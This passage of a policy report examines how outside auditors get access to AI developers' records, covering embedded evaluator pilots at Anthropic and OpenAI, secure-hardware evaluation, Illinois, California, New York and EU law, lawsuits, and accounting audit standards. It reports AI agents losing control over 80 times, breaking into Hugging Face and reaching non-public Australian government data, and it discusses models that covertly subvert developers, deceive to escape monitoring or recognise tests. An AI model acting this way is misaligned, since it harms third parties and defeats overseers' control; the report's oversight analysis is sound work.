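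The case for embedding assessors rests on the limits of testing a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model in-house, often long before public release. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. And the danger can depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model itself, for example on whether monitoring covers every deployment and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. This last point matters most for a governance audit, because auditors cannot learn how managers handle an alert by questioning the model.

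Later that month, the developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with four safety measures, including independent evaluation. The accord is one page long and doesn't explain how the evaluations should work, as Reuters noted, so the companies and their evaluators had to negotiate the details themselves.

### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work. It is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, and acknowledges that there are no settled standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

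Accenture has some advantages as an evaluator. It can hire quickly, and it doesn't depend on Anthropic for its survival, as a small nonprofit might. But the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and the evaluators' open letter opposes embedding anyone who has other significant business with the developer. This seems a more serious problem than the fee. If Faculty found that Anthropic's managers had ignored a warning about a model, Accenture would have to publish a finding that could make the joint business less attractive to customers.

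Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". Without published terms, readers can't judge whether Faculty can earn that trust. METR's eleven-week study is better evidence of what Anthropic will allow, but it doesn't establish what access Faculty will get.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI has published more about its November pilots than Anthropic has about Faculty's work. The terms differ considerably between the four organisations.

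| Assessor | Team and length | Subject | Records in scope | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Six people, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, code, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Agreed claims, models and periods; authorised staff only |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December; team size not given | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | OpenAI decides on further requests; no public results on internal-only models |
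| METR | Not given | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of model checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One training run in the first phase |
| Goodfire | Not given | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' controls, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. UA.News reports that Apollo can see the results of reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model learns from rewards), including the available reasoning and the rewards given. It can also question checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.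 The checkpoints should help Apollo find out when an unwanted behaviour began, which it couldn't do with the finished model alone.

Transluce will read safety case documents, which set out OpenAI's argument that a model is safe enough. These are probably the closest thing in the four pilots to records of a decision. A governance auditor would want to compare them with earlier drafts and staff objections, but Transluce doesn't list either among the materials it will receive.

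METR's pilot covers a single training run, but within it METR can set its own priorities, take samples, and change its searches as it learns more. That is a better way to choose evidence than having OpenAI select the transcripts, as it did at the start of the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second, broader assessment of its monitoring, subject to agreement on its scope.

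Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It plans to publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work, which seems right. The work may make models safer, but it should carry little weight as an independent assessment.

### Scope, workspace and disputes

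OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments cover scoping, a secure on-site environment, staff contact, conflicts of interest, dispute resolution and publication. Each engagement begins with an agreed scope and the accompanying access, resources and safety arrangements. OpenAI says it developed the protocols with input from the assessors.

With an agreed scope, the company knows which systems it has to open, and the assessor can cite the agreement if a manager later refuses access. But the assessor has to agree to the scope before seeing the evidence, when she knows least about where to look. Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

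Transluce will work on OpenAI's devices but can use some of its own tools and tests on the available models, which removes one of the main drawbacks of a review room. A six-week stay can still leave important work unfinished. After the summer test of the monitoring system, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but CNA reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

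Delays in resolving a dispute over access favour the company. If a disagreement over one set of records took two weeks to pass from Transluce's contact at OpenAI to the board's safety committee, a third of the pilot would be over. A shorter deadline for resolving disputes would therefore help Transluce more than another level of appeal.

Transluce's best protection is its right to report which requests OpenAI declined. A list of refusals lets readers distinguish an assessor who was denied the training records from one who never asked for them, which they normally can't do. A later assessor can also use the list to decide what to ask for first, and the company has to consider how each refusal will look when published.

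The right doesn't necessarily cover what the two sides ruled out before signing. A company that expects an awkward request can keep the subject out of the original scope, and an assessor who wants the engagement may not object. Publishing the assessor's first proposal alongside the final agreement would reveal much of what was left out.

### The pilots against Apollo's principles and METR's proposal

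In October, METR published a proposal for assessing alignment through a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and of the worst plausible outcomes from a developer's AI agents. Mother Jones quoted METR as writing that independent experiments would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". That would include training code and the company's simulation tools. METR also asked to analyse internal incidents.

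OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. Starting with the largest training run makes sense if it produces the most capable models. But METR can't tell from one run whether a problem is common across the company, and a smaller run could have produced a worse problem.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them. Apollo's pilot follows this design closely. A specific claim is easier to test than a general promise of safety, and a reader can see whether it failed. But nobody tests a claim that isn't on the list. None of Apollo's four claims covers, for example, whether a researcher's warning always reaches the person who approves a release.

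Apollo Research also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Six people for four months is a substantial commitment compared with earlier reviews. But the published terms don't appear to oblige OpenAI to delay a release or change its training if Apollo disproves a claim.

### Whether this is employee-level access

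Transluce concedes that its access falls short of an employee's, and Sydney Von Arx made the same criticism of the pilots as a whole on Boise State Public Radio, citing the limits on staff contact and the lack of Slack access. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, called METR's arrangement extremely narrow but considered the pilots a reasonable first step. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October argue that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They are in a dispute with OpenAI, but they know from experience how it deals with outside investigators.

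The critics also object that no pilot checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and this objection matters more for governance. thezvi regards that check as the main job of an embedded evaluator. An assessor could confirm that a monitor catches most bad behaviour without learning whether managers acted on its alerts. Transluce's planned follow-up on release decisions could narrow this gap, but it would last only about eight weeks and the two sides have not finalised the details.

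OpenAI expects to deepen the access over time, and Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors were already getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Access to training records and internal-only models supports her claim, because it is a real advance on what OpenAI offered a year earlier. In November 2025, OpenAI gave outside testers access by default to models it intended to release, and provided deeper access only when a test required it.

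OpenAI's other defence, that no standard exists for embedded evaluations, is weaker. It explains why the first terms might be clumsy, but Altman had already chosen a standard when he promised employee-like access. METR's wording makes that standard usable, because an assessor's access can be compared with that of an employee who studies similar questions. OpenAI could publish that comparison for each pilot, with a reason for every difference.

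Employee-level access would still not be enough for many governance audits, because most employees can't read board minutes or the chief executive's messages. A better comparison for a governance auditor is an internal auditor, whose access is supposed to be unrestricted. The September pledges don't specify which kind of employee the companies meant.

### Testing a model that neither side can fully see

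Double-blind evaluation is a technical alternative meant to avoid the argument about trust. The outside evaluator can't see the model's weights, the developer can't see the evaluator's questions, and both see only the results they agreed to release. Google and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, tested this method in August 2026.

The usual way to do this is with a processor that has a protected area, where data stays hidden even from whoever runs the machine. The developer supplies an encrypted model and the evaluator supplies encrypted questions. The chip then produces a signed statement identifying the software loaded in the protected area, a step called hardware attestation. Each side checks that this is the software both have inspected before releasing its key. The software then puts the questions to the model, and only the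 agreed output, such as a score, leaves the protected area.

The developer doesn't have to trust the evaluator with its weights, and the evaluator doesn't have to worry that the developer will train a future model on the questions. A government agency that accepted the security of the hardware might use classified questions without showing them to the developer.

Attestation has limits even for this purpose. It can confirm which software ran, but not that the model inside was the one the company gives to customers. Someone would have to match the two separately. The hardware is also vulnerable to attack. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected areas on recent Intel and AMD processors. It requires physical access, which the machine's owner has.

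This method works poorly for minutes and debates. An evaluator testing a model can write her questions in advance and learn what she needs from a score, but an auditor reading a message thread usually doesn't know beforehand what she is looking for, and each message may change her next question. An AI system could read the thread inside the protected area and report only whether anyone objected to the release. But the auditor couldn't check that answer without reading the conversation herself, because a message like "I can live with Friday" might be agreement, reluctance or sarcasm.

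The same cryptographic tools could help with the narrower problem of detecting changes to board minutes. If a company deposited a digital fingerprint of its minutes with an outsider on the day the board approved them, an auditor could later confirm that nobody had changed the text. The auditor still couldn't tell whether the minutes were accurate when approved, or whether another meeting had left no minutes.

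## Access that courts, regulators and statutes can compel

METR, Apollo and Transluce can read only what a developer agrees to show them. A court or regulator can order a developer to hand over its records, and a legislature can require it to open them to an auditor. American legislatures have barely begun to do so. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) identifies Illinois as the only state whose AI law requires an outside audit, and that requirement begins in 2028. Prosecutors have acted sooner, and in November 2026 California published a fact about OpenAI's agents that no outside assessor had reported.

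### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires companies that train the largest models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year to hire an independent auditor annually. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the starting date as January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. In this governance audit, the auditor checks whether the company has obeyed the Act's rules on safety frameworks, including the rule that it must follow its own. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls and whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority.

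The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for her work, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the Act. If she is examining the release for which the head of safety wanted two more weeks of testing, she has a strong argument for reading the minutes, the board slide and the message thread, because the company's framework has to describe how it reviews risk assessments when deciding to release a model. The company could reply that the signed release form is enough to show compliance, and the Act doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute. The Act also doesn't mention privilege, so the company's lawyers would presumably withhold legal advice as usual.

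The Act gives the auditor access to materials, but no clause entitles the auditor to interview anyone. The whistleblower section protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but it doesn't list the auditor as a recipient. After OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026, an engineer might reasonably want that protection before answering an auditor's questions.

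To protect trade secrets, confidential business information or security, the developer may also require an Illinois auditor to work on its premises and limit her note-taking and copying. She could therefore end up reading records in the same supervised room as a voluntary auditor, with almost no right to keep them, although the Act requires the company to let her in.

Illinois's rules on publication are better than those in most of the contracts that assessors have signed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must also describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the secret. Confidential business information is not a ground for redacting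 the report, although it is a ground for restricting the auditor's notes. The grounds in OpenAI's agreement with Transluce are much broader. Under the Illinois rules, a developer would have trouble justifying the redaction of a finding that an executive approved a release after reading a warning. But the developer makes the redactions itself, and no outsider checks them.

The state doesn't automatically get the full report. The developer sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, and if they ask for more, the Act again entitles them only to a redacted version. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted text, although the developer must keep it while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. If an unredacted report or an auditor's working papers do reach the state, the Act exempts them from public-records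 requests. Its drafters evidently expected that some would, perhaps through a subpoena.

Enforcement is also weak. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a first violation would cost even the smallest covered company at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. The Act doesn't list refusing the auditor a particular record as a punishable failure, so the attorney general, who alone can sue, would have to argue that an audit without necessary records isn't the audit the Act requires.

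### California and New York

California has passed three relevant laws, and none requires developers to open their records to auditors. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house, normally every three months. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public can't obtain the summaries through a records request. Developers can redact what they publish on the same grounds as in Illinois. They must keep the unredacted version for five years, but the law gives nobody a right to read it.

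SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but it defines them narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent could therefore break out of a test and enter another company's servers without the developer having to report it to the state. Illinois uses nearly the same definition. California's narrow definition probably helps explain why Californians first learned from a lawsuit how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

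The other two Californian laws, both from September 2026, regulate auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert "independent verification organizations". The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) doesn't require any developer to hire one or undergo an audit. The organizations' annual reports to the state cover their methods and funding, not what they found at a particular company. But if someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence. This gives developers a reason to let auditors in and plaintiffs a reason to ask what the auditors were allowed to read.

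AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and from January 2029 only registered auditors may examine controls that a company needs to comply with Californian law. A useful clause in the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the auditor's report to describe any "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access" available to the auditor. The report goes to the company, though, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. Licensed accountants can follow their own professional standards on reporting instead.

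The same law requires auditors to keep, for at least ten years, the documents that show the basis of their results. An auditor who had to leave all her notes in a review room would struggle to comply, so she could cite this requirement when negotiating for copies. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. The final version drops that clause and leaves confidentiality to the auditor's contract.

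New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act of December 2025 would have required an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Developers would also have had to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, which is more than Illinois now promises its own officials. The state repealed and replaced that text in March 2026. The final law, which takes effect in January 2027, has no audit requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). However, it gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so New York's terms may still change.

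At the federal level, the White House Accord of September 2026 sets no terms for access, and the companies that signed it can't be sued for ignoring it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission has the broadest powers over the records of AI developers. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, it can demand the technical documentation that a developer must keep about a general-purpose model, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, so the Commission could argue that its power covers the papers behind a release decision. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a company that refuses a request or gives misleading answers up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

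If documents aren't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, and it can ask for source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, including members of the Act's scientific panel. These experts are the nearest European equivalent to a compelled outside assessor, but they have no right of their own to a company's internal records. The panel can ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its tasks, but the Commission decides whether to send the request.

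Neither article allows the Commission to search offices, as it can in competition cases, or to interview staff. The Act also excludes research and testing on a model before it reaches the market. OpenAI might use that exclusion to resist questions about the unreleased research model that drove most of the Hugging Face attack.

Article 78 binds officials and appointed experts to confidentiality. They must protect trade secrets and source code, ask only for data they strictly need, and delete it once they no longer need it. The Act doesn't oblige the Commission to publish its evaluations, so European officials may learn a great deal about a developer's decisions without any of it reaching the public or a private auditor. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also signed a voluntary code of practice under which they give the Commission's AI Office their unredacted safety frameworks and model reports,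 a promise that Illinois officials don't have.

### The 80 incidents at OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, for unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint concerns the Hugging Face attack and other cases in which the company's agents acted without permission. According to the complaint, quoted in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted to his office that "it lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". The state claims that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

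IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure also lacks a definition of loss of control, so an agent that opened a forbidden web page and an agent that took over a server might each count as one case. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's statement that the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". That wording makes the other cases sound more alike than anyone has shown. No court has ruled on the claims.

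Still, a governance auditor asks for a number like this first, because it is the start of a complete list. METR had far more detail, but only about one incident, while the attorney general seems to have received a total with little supporting detail. The state complains that OpenAI otherwise provided little information and stonewalled its inquiry. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major developer has identified. Each side has an interest in its own account, but the exchange suggests that even an investigative subpoena, which Bonta's office served in October, doesn't produce a full set of records quickly.

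The lawsuit could reveal much more than the subpoena. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026), Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. To prove this, the state needs evidence of what people at the company knew and when. METR's timeline doesn't identify who approved the restart that led to the attack, but California's lawyers can demand records of the approval and related messages, then question the people involved under oath.

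The state also argues in its complaint that the true extent of the violations is unknown "due to OpenAI's lack of transparency and misrepresentations", as quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI points to the technical and independent reports it has published. Both claims could be accurate, since those reports are unusually detailed about one incident, while the complaint concerns the full extent of the violations.

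### What came out in Musk v. OpenAI

Private lawsuits can also expose directors' conversations. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company over its move away from its nonprofit structure. In October 2025 his lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, under oath. Sutskever testified that in 2023 he had written a 52-page memo to the independent directors, accusing Sam Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Later filings quoted private notes by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

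WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI's board hired to examine Altman's dismissal, had probably already read the memo, since it reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The firm found that the directors dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, and that his conduct did not require his removal, according to a short summary OpenAI published in March 2024. The summary did not describe Sutskever's allegations. None of METR's published accounts of its work at OpenAI mentions material of this kind.

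An auditor couldn't have planned on any of this. Musk's case was about money and corporate control, and the memo became public because it helped one side's argument. A record about a disputed safety test, however important, would have stayed in the lawyers' files unless someone needed it for a motion or at trial.

### Federal and Australian inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, an agency official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026. The agency can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony. Its investigations are normally confidential, and the material it obtains by compulsion is exempt from public-records requests under federal law. Outsiders therefore can't yet compare what it has collected with what assessors saw.

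Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach that same month, but a senator's letter has no legal force unless a congressional committee backs it with a subpoena. Committees can publish what they receive under subpoena. They also maintain that attorney-client privilege doesn't bind them, although in practice they often negotiate over it. A committee that insisted could obtain legal advice that an auditor would see only as an entry in a privilege log.

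IBTimes UK reports that California's complaint alleges OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, which gives Australia its own reason to investigate. Australian officials can read their own servers' logs without asking OpenAI, and those logs may show what the models took. The models' instructions and reasoning are in OpenAI's files, which a foreign authority usually can't get without the company's cooperation or help from American authorities. METR's work offers little to compare with these records, because METR saw almost nothing from June.

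### The limits of compulsion

Compelling access by law is slow. OpenAI invited METR's investigators, who were at its offices 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, whereas California filed its suit about four months after the attack. Sutskever's memo took two years to surface. These delays matter less for punishing a company than for deciding whether its next model is safe to release, which is usually what an auditor wants to know.

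Much of what a court compels also stays hidden from the public. The parties normally exchange documents under a protective order, which forbids them to use the material outside the case. Federal judges in California generally need compelling reasons to seal a document filed with a motion closely tied to the merits, but most documents are never filed. If California and OpenAI settle early, the public may never see the list behind the number 80. The state's lawyers couldn't simply pass the list to METR either. OpenAI can also withhold privileged documents from the state's lawyers, as it could from an auditor.

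People who expect a lawsuit may also keep fewer records. Sutskever testified that he sent his memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. A company that expects litigation must preserve the relevant records it has, but has no general duty to write down why it made a decision.

A court or regulator can overcome some of these limits by ordering an audit. The Federal Trade Commission's 2019 privacy settlement with Facebook carried a $5 billion penalty and required an independent assessor to report every two years for 20 years. The assessor had to gather and test facts independently and couldn't rely primarily on management's assertions. California has asked for an injunction against OpenAI, and a judge who grants it could attach similar conditions. An auditor appointed this way would be in place before the next incident, and OpenAI couldn't end the auditor's access because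 it disliked a report. But Facebook's assessor reported to the regulator and the company, not to the public, so a court-ordered auditor would need a separate right to publish.

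## How limits on access cap an audit opinion

Even an auditor appointed by a court will find that some records are missing, deleted or heavily redacted, and must decide what she can honestly say without them. Accountants have had rules for this for decades. These rules bind an AI evaluator only if she claims to follow them, but they suit governance audits fairly well.

### What accountants do when evidence is missing

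The main international rule is *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, or ISA 705, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Under ISA 705, the auditor asks whether the missing evidence could hide something material, meaning large or important enough to matter to readers. If so, she asks whether the possible effects are pervasive. Effects are pervasive if they spread beyond particular parts of the accounts, could represent a substantial proportion of them, or concern disclosures fundamental to readers' understanding.

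For companies listed in the United States, the PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017) gives similar rules. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance about anything other than past financial information, so it fits a governance audit best. In a governance audit, the combined procedure would run like this:

1. Before signing, the auditor reads the limits in the proposed contract. If she expects them to leave her unable to reach any conclusion, she doesn't accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it.
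2. When the company refuses a record, she looks for the same facts elsewhere. If the monitoring logs answer her question, the refusal doesn't limit her opinion.
3. If nothing else will do, she asks management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, she tells the board.
4. She asks whether the missing evidence could hide anything material. If not, she can still give a clean opinion.
5. If it could, but the possible effects are not pervasive, she gives a qualified opinion.
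6. If the possible effects are pervasive, she withdraws. If she can't withdraw, she disclaims an opinion.

The first step is in the general standard, the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022). It matters a great deal for AI audits because developers set most of their limits on access in the contract. An evaluator who accepts terms that rule out any useful conclusion shouldn't later present her disclaimer as a surprise.

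Deciding whether a gap is pervasive takes the most judgment. Suppose a company withholds 40 of its 400 records of release decisions. If all 40 concern one minor product, the gap is confined and the auditor can issue a qualified opinion. If the 40 cover every decision the safety team objected to, the gap is pervasive, because an improper override can happen only where someone objected.

American rules are stricter than international ones about restrictions that the client imposes. Under ISA 705, the auditor may qualify her opinion if the gap in evidence isn't pervasive, whereas the PCAOB says she should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client significantly restricts the audit. The American rule is better for audits of AI developers because a company that chooses which records to withhold knows what is in them, so the auditor has less reason to assume that they resemble the records she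 has seen.

Both standards also control the wording of a qualified opinion, which must say "except for the possible effects" of the gap. The PCAOB doesn't allow an auditor to write "except for the limitation on our work", because this describes her difficulty without telling readers that the company's statements might be wrong. The phrase "subject to" is too weak. The auditor must also explain why she couldn't get the evidence, which would be impossible under a contract that keeps its own terms confidential, as OpenAI's 2025 excerpts did.

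Under ISA 705, an auditor who disclaims an opinion on a company's accounts as a whole can't give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, even if the company asks for one, because the two would contradict each other. By analogy, an auditor who can't say whether an AI developer followed its safety framework shouldn't add that the developer's board oversight was satisfactory.

An audit with a narrow subject isn't necessarily missing evidence. The PCAOB lets an auditor report on a balance sheet alone, and doesn't count this as a scope limitation if she can see all the information behind it. METR took on a narrow subject when it accepted seven questions about the Hugging Face attack, but it also lacked transcripts, which was a scope limitation. Readers need to know about both, but only the missing transcripts weakened METR's answers to the questions it had accepted.

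Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a developer refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite these two standards as precedent. The standards don't go quite that far, because an adverse opinion, which states that the accounts are wrong, requires evidence that they are. A refusal normally leads to a qualification or a disclaimer, although under ISA 705 it may also change the auditor's assessment of fraud risk. An AI auditor should likewise report the refusal without claiming to know what the company was hiding.

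These texts are still changing. The FRC in Britain and the IAASA in Ireland publish their own editions, *ISA (UK) 705* (2025) and *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026). The IAASB (2026) has also amended ISAE 3000's rules on using outside experts, for engagements that begin on or after December 15, 2026. A governance auditor who hires a biologist to read test results would then need to follow the amended rules.

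### Reasonable and limited assurance

Under ISAE 3000, an auditor can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, she reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states an opinion. For limited assurance, she does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports whether anything came to her attention that suggests a material error. Even limited assurance must raise readers' confidence by a "clearly more than inconsequential" amount.

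Reasonable and limited assurance also require different work. For reasonable assurance, an auditor must evaluate the design of the relevant controls and confirm that the company has put them into practice. She must do more than ask the people responsible, and if she relies on a control, she must test whether it works. For limited assurance, she need only consider the process the company used. But if she comes across a sign of a material error, she has to investigate until she can decide whether the error is real. For example, if she finds an angry message about a release, she has to look into it before she can report that nothing came to her attention.

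| Missing evidence | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing material | "In our opinion, the developer followed its release procedure" | "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the developer did not follow it" |
| Material but confined | The same opinion, "except for the possible effects" of the gap | The same conclusion, with the same exception |
| Material and pervasive | No opinion, or withdrawal | No conclusion, or withdrawal |

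The auditor and the company choose between reasonable and limited assurance at the start, and under the standard they cannot change the terms later without a reasonable justification. Under its guidance, a lack of evidence is not an acceptable reason to move from reasonable to limited assurance, so auditors should not treat limited assurance as the natural choice when a company withholds records. Otherwise a company could refuse to share the most damaging records and still receive a report with no exceptions in it.

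### What a sample can rule out

Suppose a developer made 400 routine release decisions last year, such as updates to models already in use, and kept a record of each. The auditor wants to know how many involved an improper override, in which someone went ahead with a release despite a safety objection they had no authority to overrule. She draws 60 records at random and finds no improper overrides.

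If *K* of the *N* records contain an override and she reads *n* of them, the chance that she finds none is given by the hypergeometric formula:

P(none found) = C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* records from *a*. To get a limit at 95% confidence, she looks for the largest *K* that would still give her at least a 5% chance of finding nothing. With 400 records and a sample of 60, that number is 18:

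C(382, 60) / C(400, 60) = (340/400) × (339/399) × … × (323/383) ≈ 0.0500

With 19 improper overrides, the chance falls to about 4.2%, so she can say with 95% confidence that no more than 18 of the 400 decisions (4.5%) involved one.

If the developer withholds 40 records, she draws her 60 from the other 360. The same calculation gives a limit of 16 overrides in those 360, since C(344, 60) / C(360, 60) is about 0.0505 and one more override would lower it to 0.0417. But she knows nothing about the withheld records, and in the worst case all 40 contain overrides, so the limit is now 56 of 400, or 14%.

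If the developer picks the 60 records itself, the auditor learns only about those 60. The other 340 could all contain overrides. The true number is almost certainly far lower, but she would be basing that conclusion on her general opinion of the company, not on the sample.

| Evidence | Overrides still possible | Share of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 drawn at random from all 400 | 18 | 4.5% |
| 20 drawn at random from all 400 | 54 | 13.5% |
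| 60 drawn at random from 360, with 40 withheld | 56 | 14% |
| All 360 read, with 40 withheld | 40 | 10% |
| 60 chosen by the developer | 340 | 85% |

Withholding a tenth of the records weakens an audit opinion about as much as cutting the random sample from 60 to 20. Extra work can't fully make up for the missing records, because even if the auditor reads every record she is allowed to see, she can't rule out 40 overrides. A developer therefore helps her little by offering more time instead of those records.

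These limits assume that the list of 400 is complete and that the auditor recognises an override when she reads about one. She has to check the list against an independent source, such as the log of what the company deployed. If the records are so terse that she would notice only half of the overrides in her sample, the first limit roughly doubles, to about 37.

Eighteen possible overrides might be acceptable if they all concerned minor updates, but a single override on a new flagship model could matter more than all of them. To rule out a single override with 95% confidence by sampling, she would have to read about 380 of the 400 records. She should therefore read everything about the few major releases and sample only the routine ones. Financial auditors work similarly when they check every very large transaction and sample the rest.

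### AI Assurance Levels

Under accounting standards, the auditor judges how much access is enough. Brundage and colleagues try to settle this in advance with their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each of which links a conclusion to the access and time it requires.

| Level | Time | Access | Example of a permitted claim | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; organisation chart; written statements by the company; some staff interviews | In three weeks of testing, the auditor found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
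| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some view of the model's internals; decision records, escalation logs and incident history; interviews across departments | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release gate for this deployment | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models; authority to examine any decision; continuous access to internal safety communications | The auditor can see all major training runs, and computing records show no hidden ones above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
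| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent audit teams | The company complied with agreed restrictions even if it tried to evade them | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

The paper estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, it projected that AAL-2 would become practical by the middle of that year and that AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 if significant investment began soon.

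AAL-2 is the important step for a governance audit because it is the first level at which the auditor compares what people did with what the policy required. She still has to assume that the records she samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving her. If the company chose the records, she has no basis for the first assumption and should claim only what AAL-1 allows, however many months she spent at the company.

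"Limited assurance" at AAL-1 doesn't mean quite what it means in accounting. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that work at this level wouldn't count as an audit under the standards of some other fields. Anyone who uses the phrase in a report should specify which scale they mean.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out a second scale, which has three levels and applies only to testing models. It rates access to the model, information about it, and time separately before combining them. The separation is useful because an evaluator can rate high on one and low on another. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test the model, so deeper access would have helped them only as far as they had time to use it.

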